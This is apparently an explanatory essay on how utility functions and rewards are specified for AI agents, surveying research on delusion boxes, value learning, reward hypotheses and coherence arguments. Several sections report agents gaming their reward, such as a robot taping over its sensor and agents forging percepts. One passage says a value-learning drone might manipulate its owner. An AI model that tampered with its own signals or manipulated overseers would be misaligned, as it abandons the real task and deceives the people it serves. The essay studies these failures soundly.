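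The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to represent incomplete preferences without the completeness axiom, in effect replacing the single utility function with a set of them. There may then be no single best choice. Suppose the set contains one function that ranks three options X, Y, Z and another that ranks them Z, Y, X. A rule that permits only options ranked first by some function excludes Y. Aumann's rule also permits Y, because neither X nor Z beats it under both functions. A designer who writes down a single U has already made these choices, perhaps without noticing.

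### States, interaction histories or percepts

An observer with full access to the environment could compute U from the state history. The agent has only its percepts and a record of its own actions. If the designer wants the agent to calculate utilities, they must decide what the utility function takes as input. The input could be the percepts alone, the interaction history, or the environment's states, which the agent would have to infer.

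A small example shows how much this can matter. A robot has one dirty square to clean and acts twice. Each time, it can either suck, which removes the dirt with probability 0.8, or put tape over its dirt sensor, which then always reads Clean. Once clean, the square stays clean. The robot knows these rules. One utility function counts the steps after which the square is clean, and the other counts the Clean readings.

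| Plan | Expected clean steps | Expected Clean readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suck twice | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Suck, then tape if still dirty | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Tape, then suck | 0.8 | 2 |
| Tape, then do nothing | 0 | 2 |

A robot that maximises clean steps sucks twice, but one that maximises Clean readings first tapes over its sensor. It then has no reason to clean, and even a tiny penalty for sucking would make it stop. The tape gains it 0.24 readings, exactly the amount by which cleaning without the tape falls short of a perfect score. If sucking always worked, the tape would offer no advantage.

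### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), generalise the tape to a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent modify its own percepts. The box sits between the environment and the agent and applies a function d to each percept. At each step, the agent chooses both a program for d and an ordinary action for the environment. At first, d leaves percepts unchanged. The agent doesn't know about the box in advance but can discover it by exploring.

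Their first agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each percept and maximises its future rewards. Let P be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it.

1. If it uses the box, it can set its reward to 1 whenever the box exists, so it expects at least P per step.
2. If it doesn't, it expects at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if it would get the maximum reward in every environment without a box.
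3. Using the box is therefore better once P > P × r̄ + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r̄).

The threshold is 2/3 for an honest average of 0.5 and about 0.91 for an honest average of 0.9. The agent may switch earlier, because step 2 may overestimate the value of the honest option. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration can make P as high as necessary, so the agent eventually uses the box whenever r̄ is below 1.

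The argument also covers agents without a reward signal. A goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its percepts show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If faking success takes three forged percepts and the real task takes eight steps, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2³⁻⁸, or about 3%. A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility for correctly predicting its next percept, makes the box produce a predictable sequence. Both agents blind themselves to the environment, whereas the reward-maximising agent needs to forge only the reward and can still see everything else.

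Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing about the environment behind the box from percepts it writes itself, so Ring and Orseau argue that, at least in its optimal form, it won't use the box consistently. Its utility, too, depends only on the interaction history, so using percepts in a utility function isn't enough to cause the problem. The problem arises when forged percepts score as well as genuine ones. Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and give supporting arguments, since not all of them have rigorous proofs.

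### Dewey's proposal

Daniel Dewey, in *Learning What to Value* (2011), argues that maximising reward doesn't match human goals, and that such an agent will change its environment to get rewards whether or not it does what its designers wanted. He proposes an agent that has a set of possible utility functions over interaction histories and learns which to give the most weight. To evaluate an action, the agent does the following:

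1. It considers every interaction history h′ that might follow and the probability of each.
2. For each h′, it calculates how probable each utility function U would be, given everything in h′ as evidence.
3. It averages the utilities of h′ using those probabilities.
4. It averages the results over all the possible histories.

The value of action a after history h is therefore

Σ P(h′ | h, a) Σ P(U | h′) U(h′),

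where the first sum is over histories and the second over utility functions. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

The LessWrong post *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. Suppose the drone gives a 60% probability to a utility function that assigns 1 to delivery at work and 0 to delivery at home, and 40% to the reverse. Flying straight to work has an expected utility of 0.6. If the drone can first get a reliable answer from the owner, and asking lowers utility by 0.1, then asking has an expected utility of 0.9. The drone asks because, in each possible future, the owner's answer determines which utility function gets the weight.

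The drone gains nothing by forging a picture of a delivered sandwich if all its candidate utility functions value real deliveries and its history shows that it forged the picture. But the designers must still specify P(U | h′), the rule for what counts as evidence about the owner's wishes. If that rule counts any answer from the owner as evidence, however the drone obtained it, the drone may do better by manipulating the owner.

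### Can a utility over interactions reach the outside world?

In *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), Alex Mennen criticises an earlier proposal to assign utility to the entire sequence of actions and observations. (AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent for unknown environments.) Mennen objects that such a function still takes as input only what the agent can see, not what is happening outside the agent.

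This is a problem if the designer writes the utility function in terms of appearances. But given a prior over environments, any state-based utility U has an equivalent over interaction histories:

u(h) = E[U | h],

the expected utility of the state history, given everything the agent has done and perceived. Averaging u over complete interaction histories gives the same result as averaging U over state histories, so both functions rank all policies in the same order.

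In the tape example, the history "tape, [Clean], suck, [Clean]" has a utility of 0.8. The floor was certainly dirty after the first action and had an 80% chance of being clean after the second. The robot can work this out only because the history includes its actions. The readings alone, [Clean] and [Clean], would be the same if it had cleaned the floor on its first attempt.

The designer must also decide how to score histories that stop early. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to general utility functions over interaction histories. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict percepts only up to a certain point, which some researchers interpret as a chance of death. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 at every step. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the agent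 receives it. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ.

If a history that stops is worth only the payments received so far, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. We could instead score the stopped history as if it had continued with the lowest possible payments, 1 per step here. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the riskier policy is better. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the end of a hypothesis's predictions corresponds to death, so probability theory alone doesn't determine which score to use.

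### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the states in that model. It works like this:

1. During a training period, the agent explores, using a temporary utility function that rewards learning.
2. It selects the single most probable model of its interaction history. This is the program q that maximises P(h | q) × ρ(q), where the prior ρ(q) favours short programs.
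3. It matches a description supplied by the designer, such as "John Smith is healthy", to something in the model.
4. It scores a history by averaging the utility over the state histories z that the model considers possible:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z).

Hibbard tests the idea on two small environments with delusion boxes. In one, a true-or-false variable keeps its value for four steps and is then set at random. The agent can observe the variable when the box is off, and it gets 1 point whenever its previous action matches the variable's current value. If it watches the variable, it can predict the value on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. With the box on, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

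In both examples, the utility function rewards the agent for matching an environment variable that it can't always predict, so accurate percepts are useful. If the environment were deterministic, the agent could learn an accurate model and then predict everything without looking, and Hibbard acknowledges that it would then stop valuing observations. He also notes that the designer's description might match nothing in the learned model, or several things. He argues from these examples and doesn't prove that agents of this kind avoid delusion in general.

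The more serious limitation is that the model has to be right. Suppose the robot with the tape gives probability m to a false model in which taping the sensor cleans the floor. Taping and then sucking yields 2 clean steps if that model is true and 0.8 if it isn't, so the expected total is 0.8 + 1.2m. When m exceeds 0.8, this is better than sucking first. If the robot uses only its single most probable model, as Hibbard proposes, it tapes the sensor as soon as m exceeds 0.5. It then behaves like the robot that maximises Clean readings, even though its utility function depends on the state of the floor.

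Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the approach requires an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than self-delusion. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

However, a delusion box can also hide the evidence that would correct the model. While the tape is on, both of the robot's models predict a Clean reading, so the robot can tell them apart only by removing the tape or using another sensor. Hibbard's agents can switch the box off during training. When they do, they find that the environment's variables have continued as if the box had never been on, which shows that it changed only the percepts.

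## When can a utility over histories be written as a sum of rewards?

The vacuum cleaner's score for clean floors is a sum of points earned step by step. Most work in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, gives every task this form. The agent receives a reward at each step and maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 1 this is a plain sum. The designer then needs one number for each kind of step instead of one for each possible history. If the rewards and the next state depend only on the current state and action, the agent can also choose well without looking back at its past.

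### Stationary preferences

In their chapter on sequential decisions, Russell and Norvig start with a utility function on histories and assume that the agent's preferences are *stationary*, meaning that if two histories begin with the same reward, the agent ranks them as it would with that reward removed. They conclude that rewards can only be combined by adding them, with or without a discount.

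In AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.4*, students show that preferences aren't stationary if a history is worth the largest reward in it. A reward of 3 is better than a reward of 1, but if a reward of 5 comes before each, both histories are worth 5. An agent with this utility function must remember what it has already received to decide how hard to try for the 3.

The idea of stationarity comes from economics. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) showed that a few simple postulates about the utility of consumption over an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption programmes. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives the example that, under stationarity, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. People often violate this, so economists developed models without a constant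 discount factor.

*Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) corrects some technical errors in Koopmans' original analysis, including an unnoticed implication that utility must be bounded. In the corrected version, preferences fit a discounted sum if and only if they satisfy stationarity and several other conditions. The most important of these is that trade-offs between the first two periods don't depend on what happens later. The others include continuity and a limit on how much the remote future counts.

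Stationarity alone doesn't guarantee that a utility can be written as a sum of rewards with a constant discount factor. Suppose careful cleaning earns a robot 1 point and multiplies the value of everything that follows by 0.9. Rushing earns 2 points but wears out the machine, so it multiplies what follows by 0.5. Idling earns nothing and has a factor of 0.9. Adding the same first step to two histories never changes their order, so these preferences are stationary. If the robot will idle forever afterward, rushing is worth 2 and careful cleaning is worth 1. If it will clean carefully forever afterward, which is worth 10, rushing is worth 7 and careful cleaning is worth 10. With a constant discount factor, the comparison between rushing and careful cleaning couldn't depend on what comes next. The economists Becker and Boyd study *recursive utility*, a general class of functions that similarly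 combine current consumption with the utility of the future and allow impatience to vary with the path.

A constant discount does have a practical advantage, which is that it removes the clock from the robot's decisions. In the vacuum world with a penalty for moving, a robot in a clean square A gained from checking B only if it had more than three steps left. Suppose it now runs forever with discount factor γ. Moving costs 1 point, and with probability 1/2 it leads to an extra point at every step from the next one on. The expected gain is

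½ × γ/(1 − γ) − 1,

which is positive if γ is above 2/3, whatever the time. The two thresholds match, because discounting by γ has the same effect as a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends after each step. With γ = 2/3, the expected life is three steps.

### Preferences that ignore the past

Koopmans worked with fixed streams of consumption. To cover uncertain outcomes, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom to the four in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It is called *memorylessness*: when an agent compares lotteries over what happens from its current state on, it can ignore how it got there. Write x·h for the history that begins with step x and continues with h. All five axioms hold if and only if there is a reward r(x) and a positive multiplier m(x) for every step such that

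u(x·h) = r(x) + m(x) u(h).

The main part of the proof uses memorylessness, which means that putting x in front of every possible future leaves the agent's preferences among those futures unchanged. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem determines the utility function except for its zero point and unit, so the utilities with x in front can differ from those without it only by an added constant, r(x), and a positive factor, m(x). A designer therefore has to specify two numbers per step, and the robot that can rush fits this format exactly.

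To get a plain sum, with m(x) = 1 everywhere, they replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, *additivity*. It implies, for example, that an agent is indifferent between these two coin tosses:

- heads gives x followed by h, and tails gives nothing
- heads gives x alone, and tails gives h alone

If h is worth 10 and x is rushing, the first toss is worth 7/2 = 3.5 and the second is worth (2 + 10)/2 = 6. The robot isn't indifferent between them, so no plain sum of rewards represents its preferences.

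An even stronger axiom applies when only the final result matters, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in figure skating. The utility of a history is then φ(last state) − φ(first state), for some function φ of a single state. The reward at each step can be the change in φ, since the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added.

### The cliff example

Whether a rational agent could need a variable multiplier is the subject of Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. His example is a walker who goes along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. The walker can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities:

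| Route | Utility |
| --- | --- |
| Stay on the high path | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 |
| Stay on the low path | 100 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| From the middle path, take one step, then jump down | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| From the high path, take one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

No reward function on the three paths with a fixed discount factor γ below 1 can produce these numbers, although nothing about them looks irrational. Taking one step on the high path and then following a route worth 70 is worth 60, so the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. Similarly, the reward for a step on the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, which is larger by 10(1 − γ). Staying on a path forever is worth its reward per step divided by 1 − γ, so for every γ the middle path is worth 10 points more than the high path, when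 it should be worth 50 points less. With γ = 0.9, for example, the middle path is worth −20 and the high path −30.

A variable factor solves this. If a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, and a step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, the values match the table.

Pitis derives this form from seven axioms. Four are versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The other three require that the agent doesn't care about actions it would never get to take, that it ranks plans the same way before and after taking the action that leads to them, and that the remote future eventually stops mattering. The factor can even be greater than 1. Suppose each attempt to stay on the high path pays 25 and has a factor of 1.2, but half the time the walker trips and slides to the middle path, from which the best route is worth 80. The value U of trying to stay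 up satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80),

so U = 182.5. The sum would be infinite for a walker who never tripped, but the probability of this is zero.

Economists had earlier ruled out factors above 1 by requiring every conceivable sequence of steps to have bounded utility. Pitis replies that an agent needn't evaluate sequences that can't occur, such as a chess game that repeats the same opening pawn move forever.

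A designer who wants only the best behaviour can still use a fixed discount. Pitis proves that if an optimal policy exists, then for any γ below 1 some reward function makes the same policy optimal and gives it the correct value. Let U* be the utility of an action or state when the agent acts optimally from then on. The reward for each action is U* for that action minus γ times the expected U* of the next state. These rewards can still rank inferior policies in the wrong order, as they do with the high and middle paths. This is harmless for a perfectly rational agent, but an agent with limited computation may have to settle for an inferior policy and could then choose the wrong one.

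### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed what he called the *reward hypothesis*: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to determine exactly what this requires. They make the following assumptions:

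- A goal is a set of preferences between probability distributions over finite interaction histories.
- The agent prefers one policy to another if it prefers the histories produced so far from some step onward.
- The reward and discount factor at each step depend only on the latest percept and action, and the discount factor is between 0 and 1.

They then add a fifth axiom to the usual four. For each step x there must be a factor γ(x) such that putting x in front of two histories multiplies the gap between their utilities by γ(x). They write this as indifference between two gambles, so that the axiom is about preferences and doesn't presuppose utilities. The five axioms hold if and only if

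u(x·h) = r(x) + γ(x) u(h).

Bowling and colleagues have also formalised this theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The largest-reward utility fails the fifth axiom because the factor for a reward of 5 would have to be both 0 and 1. An earlier 5 removes the gap between 3 and 1 but leaves the gap between 8 and 6 unchanged.

By contrast, the goal-reaching utility from the previous section can be written as a sum of rewards. The step that reaches the goal has a reward of 1 and a factor of 0, so nothing after it affects the utility. All other steps have a reward of 0 and a factor of 1, or 1/2 if the designer wants the robot to hurry.

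Some common objectives violate one of the original four axioms instead. In a *constrained* problem, the agent maximises one expected total while keeping another within a limit. For example, a designer wants a robot to clean as much as possible with an expected noise level of at most 1. Plan A gives 5 units of cleaning and no noise. Plan B gives 8 units but has a noise level of 2, so the designer must choose A. If a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out the plan or stays switched off, A gives 2.5 expected units of cleaning and B gives 4. B's expected noise level is then 1, which is within the limit, so the designer prefers B. This reversal violates Independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and another that violates Continuity.

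Another of their examples penalises risk. The agent first gets a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer values the average total minus c times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward requires the agent to remember it, but always gives a total of exactly 1, which is better if c is greater than 2.

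Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and suggest including the first reward in the state. This makes it possible to reward the best policy, but it doesn't reproduce the designer's preferences in general, because penalising variance also violates Independence. With c = 3, a certain total of 1 is worth 1 and a coin toss between totals of 1 and 2 is worth 0.75. Mixing each equally with a certain total of 2 changes their values to 0.75 and about 1.19, which reverses their order. No reward function can reproduce this reversal, however much of the history it uses, because an expected sum of rewards always satisfies Independence.

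### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task that describe the behaviour a designer wants: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of histories. For each kind, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

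"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, though the designer doesn't care which. If the state is just the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies (always up, always down, always left and always right) better than all others.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms, whatever it does, and must use its brush in one room and its mop in the other. Its value is the reward from room 1 plus the reward from room 2, each weighted by when the robot is there. The rewards in each room don't depend on what the robot does in the other, so

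V(brush, mop) + V(mop, brush) = V(brush, brush) + V(mop, mop).

If both acceptable policies have the highest possible value, the two unacceptable ones must have it too. The designer can avoid this by including the robot's last action in the state and rewarding the robot for switching. Similarly, the designer can reward the robot on the grid for repeating its last move.

Abel and colleagues also describe a task in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in a state that neither reaches. Rewards can't distinguish these policies, but neither can any utility over histories, since the policies produce exactly the same histories. Bowling and colleagues' assumptions rule out such a task.

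A designer who wants a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can easily express it with rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest a reward of +1 for every action that matches the policy and −1 for every other action. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves little for the agent to work out.

Abel and colleagues developed an efficient algorithm to test whether a Markov reward can express a given task in a finite environment. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often each one visits each state, with later visits discounted, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then uses linear programming to find rewards, if any exist, that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than these neighbours. They tested random sets of policies in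 small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets could not be expressed. The fraction that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Even when a suitable reward exists in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that works in all of them. This is a problem for a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) goes beyond counterexamples for agents with a fixed discount rate. For each of three ways of specifying a ranking of policies, it derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express that ranking.

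### Turning a utility into rewards

These limits apply to rewards that depend only on the latest step. If rewards can depend on the whole history, a designer can write any utility U over histories of a fixed length T as a sum of rewards. The simplest method is to give zero reward until the last step and then a reward of U(h), where h is the full history. The total is U(h) for every history, so the agent ranks all policies as before. But it gets no feedback until then, which makes learning slow.

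The designer can also pay in instalments. Let v(h) be the utility of the history so far. After each further step x, the agent receives

v(h·x) − v(h).

The intermediate values cancel, so the total is the final value minus the starting value, and the starting value is the same for every policy. In the largest-reward example, an agent whose original rewards are 5, 3 and 8 receives new rewards of 5, 0 and 3, which add up to 8.

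If the utility function applies only to complete histories, the designer must estimate the utility of incomplete ones. Stuart Armstrong's post *Utility versus Reward function* uses the expected utility if the agent followed a fixed default policy from then on. Over a finite horizon, this method converts utilities to rewards for any default policy. Converting rewards to utilities is easier, since the utility of a history can be its total reward.

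The default has to be the same for every policy being compared. If the designer calculated each agent's estimate from that agent's own policy, good and bad surprises would cancel out on average, and every policy would have an expected total reward of zero.

Several aims from the previous section can be converted in this way:

| Aim | Payment | What the designer must keep track of |
| --- | --- | --- |
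| Reach a goal | 1 on first reaching it | whether the agent has reached it |
| Meet a deadline | the quality of the work when the agent finishes on time | the time and whether the work is finished |
| Never visit a place twice | −1 on the first return | every place visited |
| Keep a promise | −1 on the first broken promise | every open promise and its deadline |

The conversion doesn't make a complicated aim simple, because the reward function must include whatever memory the aim requires. Some aims require only a single bit, but in general the reward function needs the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may not be able to calculate such rewards. Armstrong's equivalence also assumes an agent that calculates every probability perfectly.

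Rewards can also be negative, as in the last two rows of the table, but some theories don't allow this. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, for example, requires non-negative rewards that sum to at most 1.

Discounting creates another difficulty, because a bounded utility function may then require unbounded rewards. To cancel a discount factor γ, the designer has to divide the reward at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, this multiplies the reward at step 100 by about 38,000. Suppose the utility of a history increases by 1/t² for each step t at which the agent chooses a certain action. The total utility can never exceed about 1.64, but the corresponding reward is 1/(t²γᵗ), which grows without limit for every γ below 1. Armstrong gives a similar example.

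An infinite horizon has no last step, so the method works only if the running estimate converges to the true utility. Armstrong's counterexample has two actions, a and b. The utility is 1 if the agent chooses a forever and 0 if it ever chooses b. If the default policy is always to choose b, the estimate is 0 after every finite history, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to choose a. The designer can fix this example by making a the default, so that the agent gets a reward of -1 the first time it chooses b.

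For other utility functions, no running estimate converges to the correct utility on every history. Suppose a robot can go to square A or square B at each step, and its utility is 1 if it visits A infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Assume that some running estimate does converge to the correct utility on every history. Let the robot stay in A until the estimate rises above 2/3, which must happen because staying in A forever is worth 1. Then let it stay in B until the estimate falls below 1/3, which must happen because staying in B forever is worth 0. If the robot keeps alternating like this, the estimate never converges, which contradicts the assumption. A running total of rewards is such an estimate, so no reward function has a total equal to this utility on every history, even if the rewards depend on everything that has happened so far.

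## If any behaviour maximises some utility, what makes a system an agent?

A utility function over whole histories can reward almost anything, including the exact behaviour of a particular machine. Every deterministic agent function therefore maximises some utility function. To prove this, take any such function f, however foolish, and define the utility of an interaction history h as

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that f prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

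1. An agent that runs f only ever produces histories in which every action is the one f prescribes, so all of them have utility 1.
2. Its expected utility is therefore 1, whatever the environment and whatever the prior.
3. No history has a utility above 1, so no other agent function can do better.

If every percept has some chance of occurring at every step, f is also the only function that scores this well, because any other function has some chance of departing from f and scoring 0. A vacuum cleaner that drives against the left-hand wall forever is perfectly rational under a utility function that rewards doing so.

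Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses a version that gives 1 point for each step on which the action matches. This is equivalent to the all-or-nothing version if the agent's life has a fixed length, but not if its actions affect how long it lives. Suppose f sends a robot down the stairs on step 3, which destroys it, and the robot could otherwise run for ten steps. Obeying f scores 3 points. Disobeying once and obeying on the other nine scores 9, provided f doesn't send it back to the stairs. The all-or-nothing version avoids this problem.

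An agent function that chooses at random can also maximise a utility function, such as one that is 0 for every history, but it is never the only function to do so. It is equivalent to a random draw from deterministic agent functions, so its score is the average of theirs, and the best of them does at least as well. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a precise version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They let the goal be an event that the agent tries to bring about at least once, and they show that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is uniquely optimal for some combination of environment and goal.

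The result can fail for agents with limited memory. McGregor and colleagues give an example based on the *absent-minded driver* from game theory. In a simple version, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits or never exits, he never gets home. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he gets home a quarter of the time.

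### Actions that leave no trace

The construction needs a record of the agent's actions. Russell and Subramanian's utility functions take only the state history, and different actions can produce the same history. When the vacuum cleaner is in a clean square A, sucking, moving left and doing nothing all leave the state unchanged. A robot that sits still there and one that sucks forever produce the same state history, so no utility function over state histories can favour one over the other. A designer could distinguish them by adding an electricity meter to the environment.

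Without such a trace, f still maximises a utility function that gives every history the same value, but so does every other agent function. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, who try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, have known since the field began that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything the agent does.

Restricting utilities to states can also rule out some explanations of behaviour. Suppose a robot can go to A, go to B or press a button that sends it to one of them at random, and the state records only where it ends up. Pressing the button is worth the average of A and B, so it can't be better than both. A robot that always presses it is either indifferent between A and B or not maximising any utility over where it ends up. A utility over interaction histories can explain the same behaviour by rewarding the button press itself.

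### What coherence arguments establish

The trivial construction became important in a dispute about advanced AI. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. It ends up where it started, $150 poorer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that strong enough optimisation should eliminate this kind of waste, so we can't predict any way in which a very capable agent will fail to act like an expected utility maximiser. Arguments like this are called *coherence arguments*.

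Shah objects that coherence arguments don't show that an agent that maximises expected utility will be goal-directed, in the ordinary sense of behaving as if it were aiming at something. Every policy maximises the expectation of some utility function, so knowing that a system does so doesn't rule out any behaviour. In a deterministic world, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitive preferences, and an observer can always construct these by ranking the history that occurred above all the others. Shah disputes the inference from intelligence to goal-directedness, but leaves open whether people are likely to build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

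Richard Ngo examines the circular trip in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). If utility depends on the whole history, the traveller may like travelling in a circle. If each state has a fixed utility, the trip looks like a mistake, provided the traveller could have stayed put.

Suppose an agent can start in any of the three cities and each day either stays where it is or travels free to another. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rules for choosing the next city from the current one, and a utility over histories can make any of them uniquely best. If the agent instead adds up a fixed value for the city it is in each day, only the three rules that go straight to one city and stay there can be uniquely best. Travelling in a circle is then optimal only if all three cities are equally good, and never if travel costs money.

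Restricting the domain of the utility function therefore gives coherence some content. But Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires this restriction, and that it excludes reasonable goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. Any single state might lack the information to determine whether this happened, since the records could be lost or false. Ngo credits Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

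The word "same" is also a problem, because the traveller who returns to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. As with regret in the Allais example, a theory that lets such details matter rules out no series of choices, even if utility is defined over states. We can ignore the details that humans find unimportant, but then the conclusion depends on our judgement as well as on the theorem. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the post's general argument.

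*There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes a different step, the claim that agents must waste resources unless they maximise expected utility. It argues that none of the theorems people usually cite, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, implies this. An agent with incomplete preferences might be an exception. Someone who can't rank a military career against the priesthood might give up a well-paid army post to become a priest, and later leave the priesthood for a worse-paid army post. They could avoid this loss without ranking the two careers, by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already given up.

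In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that coherence can matter without being logically necessary. An agent that cares about something has a reason to fix its inconsistencies, developers select systems that get things done, and competition favours systems that don't waste resources. Training could also make systems more coherent. If developers grade a system on the money it has left at the end, they train it not to pay for trips that take it back to where it started.

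These replies are plausible, but they add a premise about what the agent values or what its developers reward. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness. Whether future systems will have preferences mainly about outcomes depends on how people build and train them, and representation theorems can't settle it.

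### Requiring a simple utility function

Another response is to ask whether a utility function gives a shorter description of behaviour than other explanations do. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as an expected utility maximiser. He compares two programs that predict a robot that only twitches. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world and picks the action that maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of twitching and 0 to everything else. The second program is longer and predicts nothing more.

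The tailor-made utility function fails this test because it contains a copy of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A program that uses this utility to predict the robot needs a full description of f as well as code to maximise the utility. By contrast, someone who knows the rules of chess can predict many of a chess program's moves by working out how to win, without knowing its code.

Program length depends on the programming language, though only up to an additive constant. Fernandez also discusses a more practical version, in which the best model is the one most useful to a particular observer with limited time. This makes goal-directedness depend on the observer's knowledge. One commenter objects that many people's best available model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal, which is no reason to fear that laptops will take over the world. Another points out that the test may not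 help with a proposed AI design, because applying it involves working out how the system would behave, which is what we wanted to know.

### Agents and devices

Russell and Norvig avoid the problem by treating agenthood only as a tool for analysis. We can regard the clock in their 1995 chapter as either an inanimate object or a simple agent. As an agent, it has an empty percept sequence, and most clocks always take the right action, moving their hands correctly. Both descriptions are accurate, but calling a clock an agent adds little to the analysis.

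The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a similar idea. Taking the *physical stance* means predicting a system from its physical constitution and the laws of physics. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating it as a rational agent and predicting what it will do from its supposed beliefs and desires. (An intermediate *design stance* relies on what the system is designed to do.)

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies this to a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing program. We could describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The neural network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description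 of the network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

They turn this into a calculation:

1. Take a set of possible *devices*, which are rules that map inputs directly to outputs. Calculate the probability that each rule gives to the observed actions, and average these to get D.
2. Take a set of possible goals. For each one, work out the best actions, and assume that an agent with this goal usually takes one of them but sometimes makes a mistake. Average the resulting probabilities of the observed actions to get G.
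3. Starting from equal odds, the probability that the system is an agent is G/(G + D).

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the type of cell in front of it, which still allows nearly 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The scores below are −ln D and −ln G, so a lower score means a better prediction.

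| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
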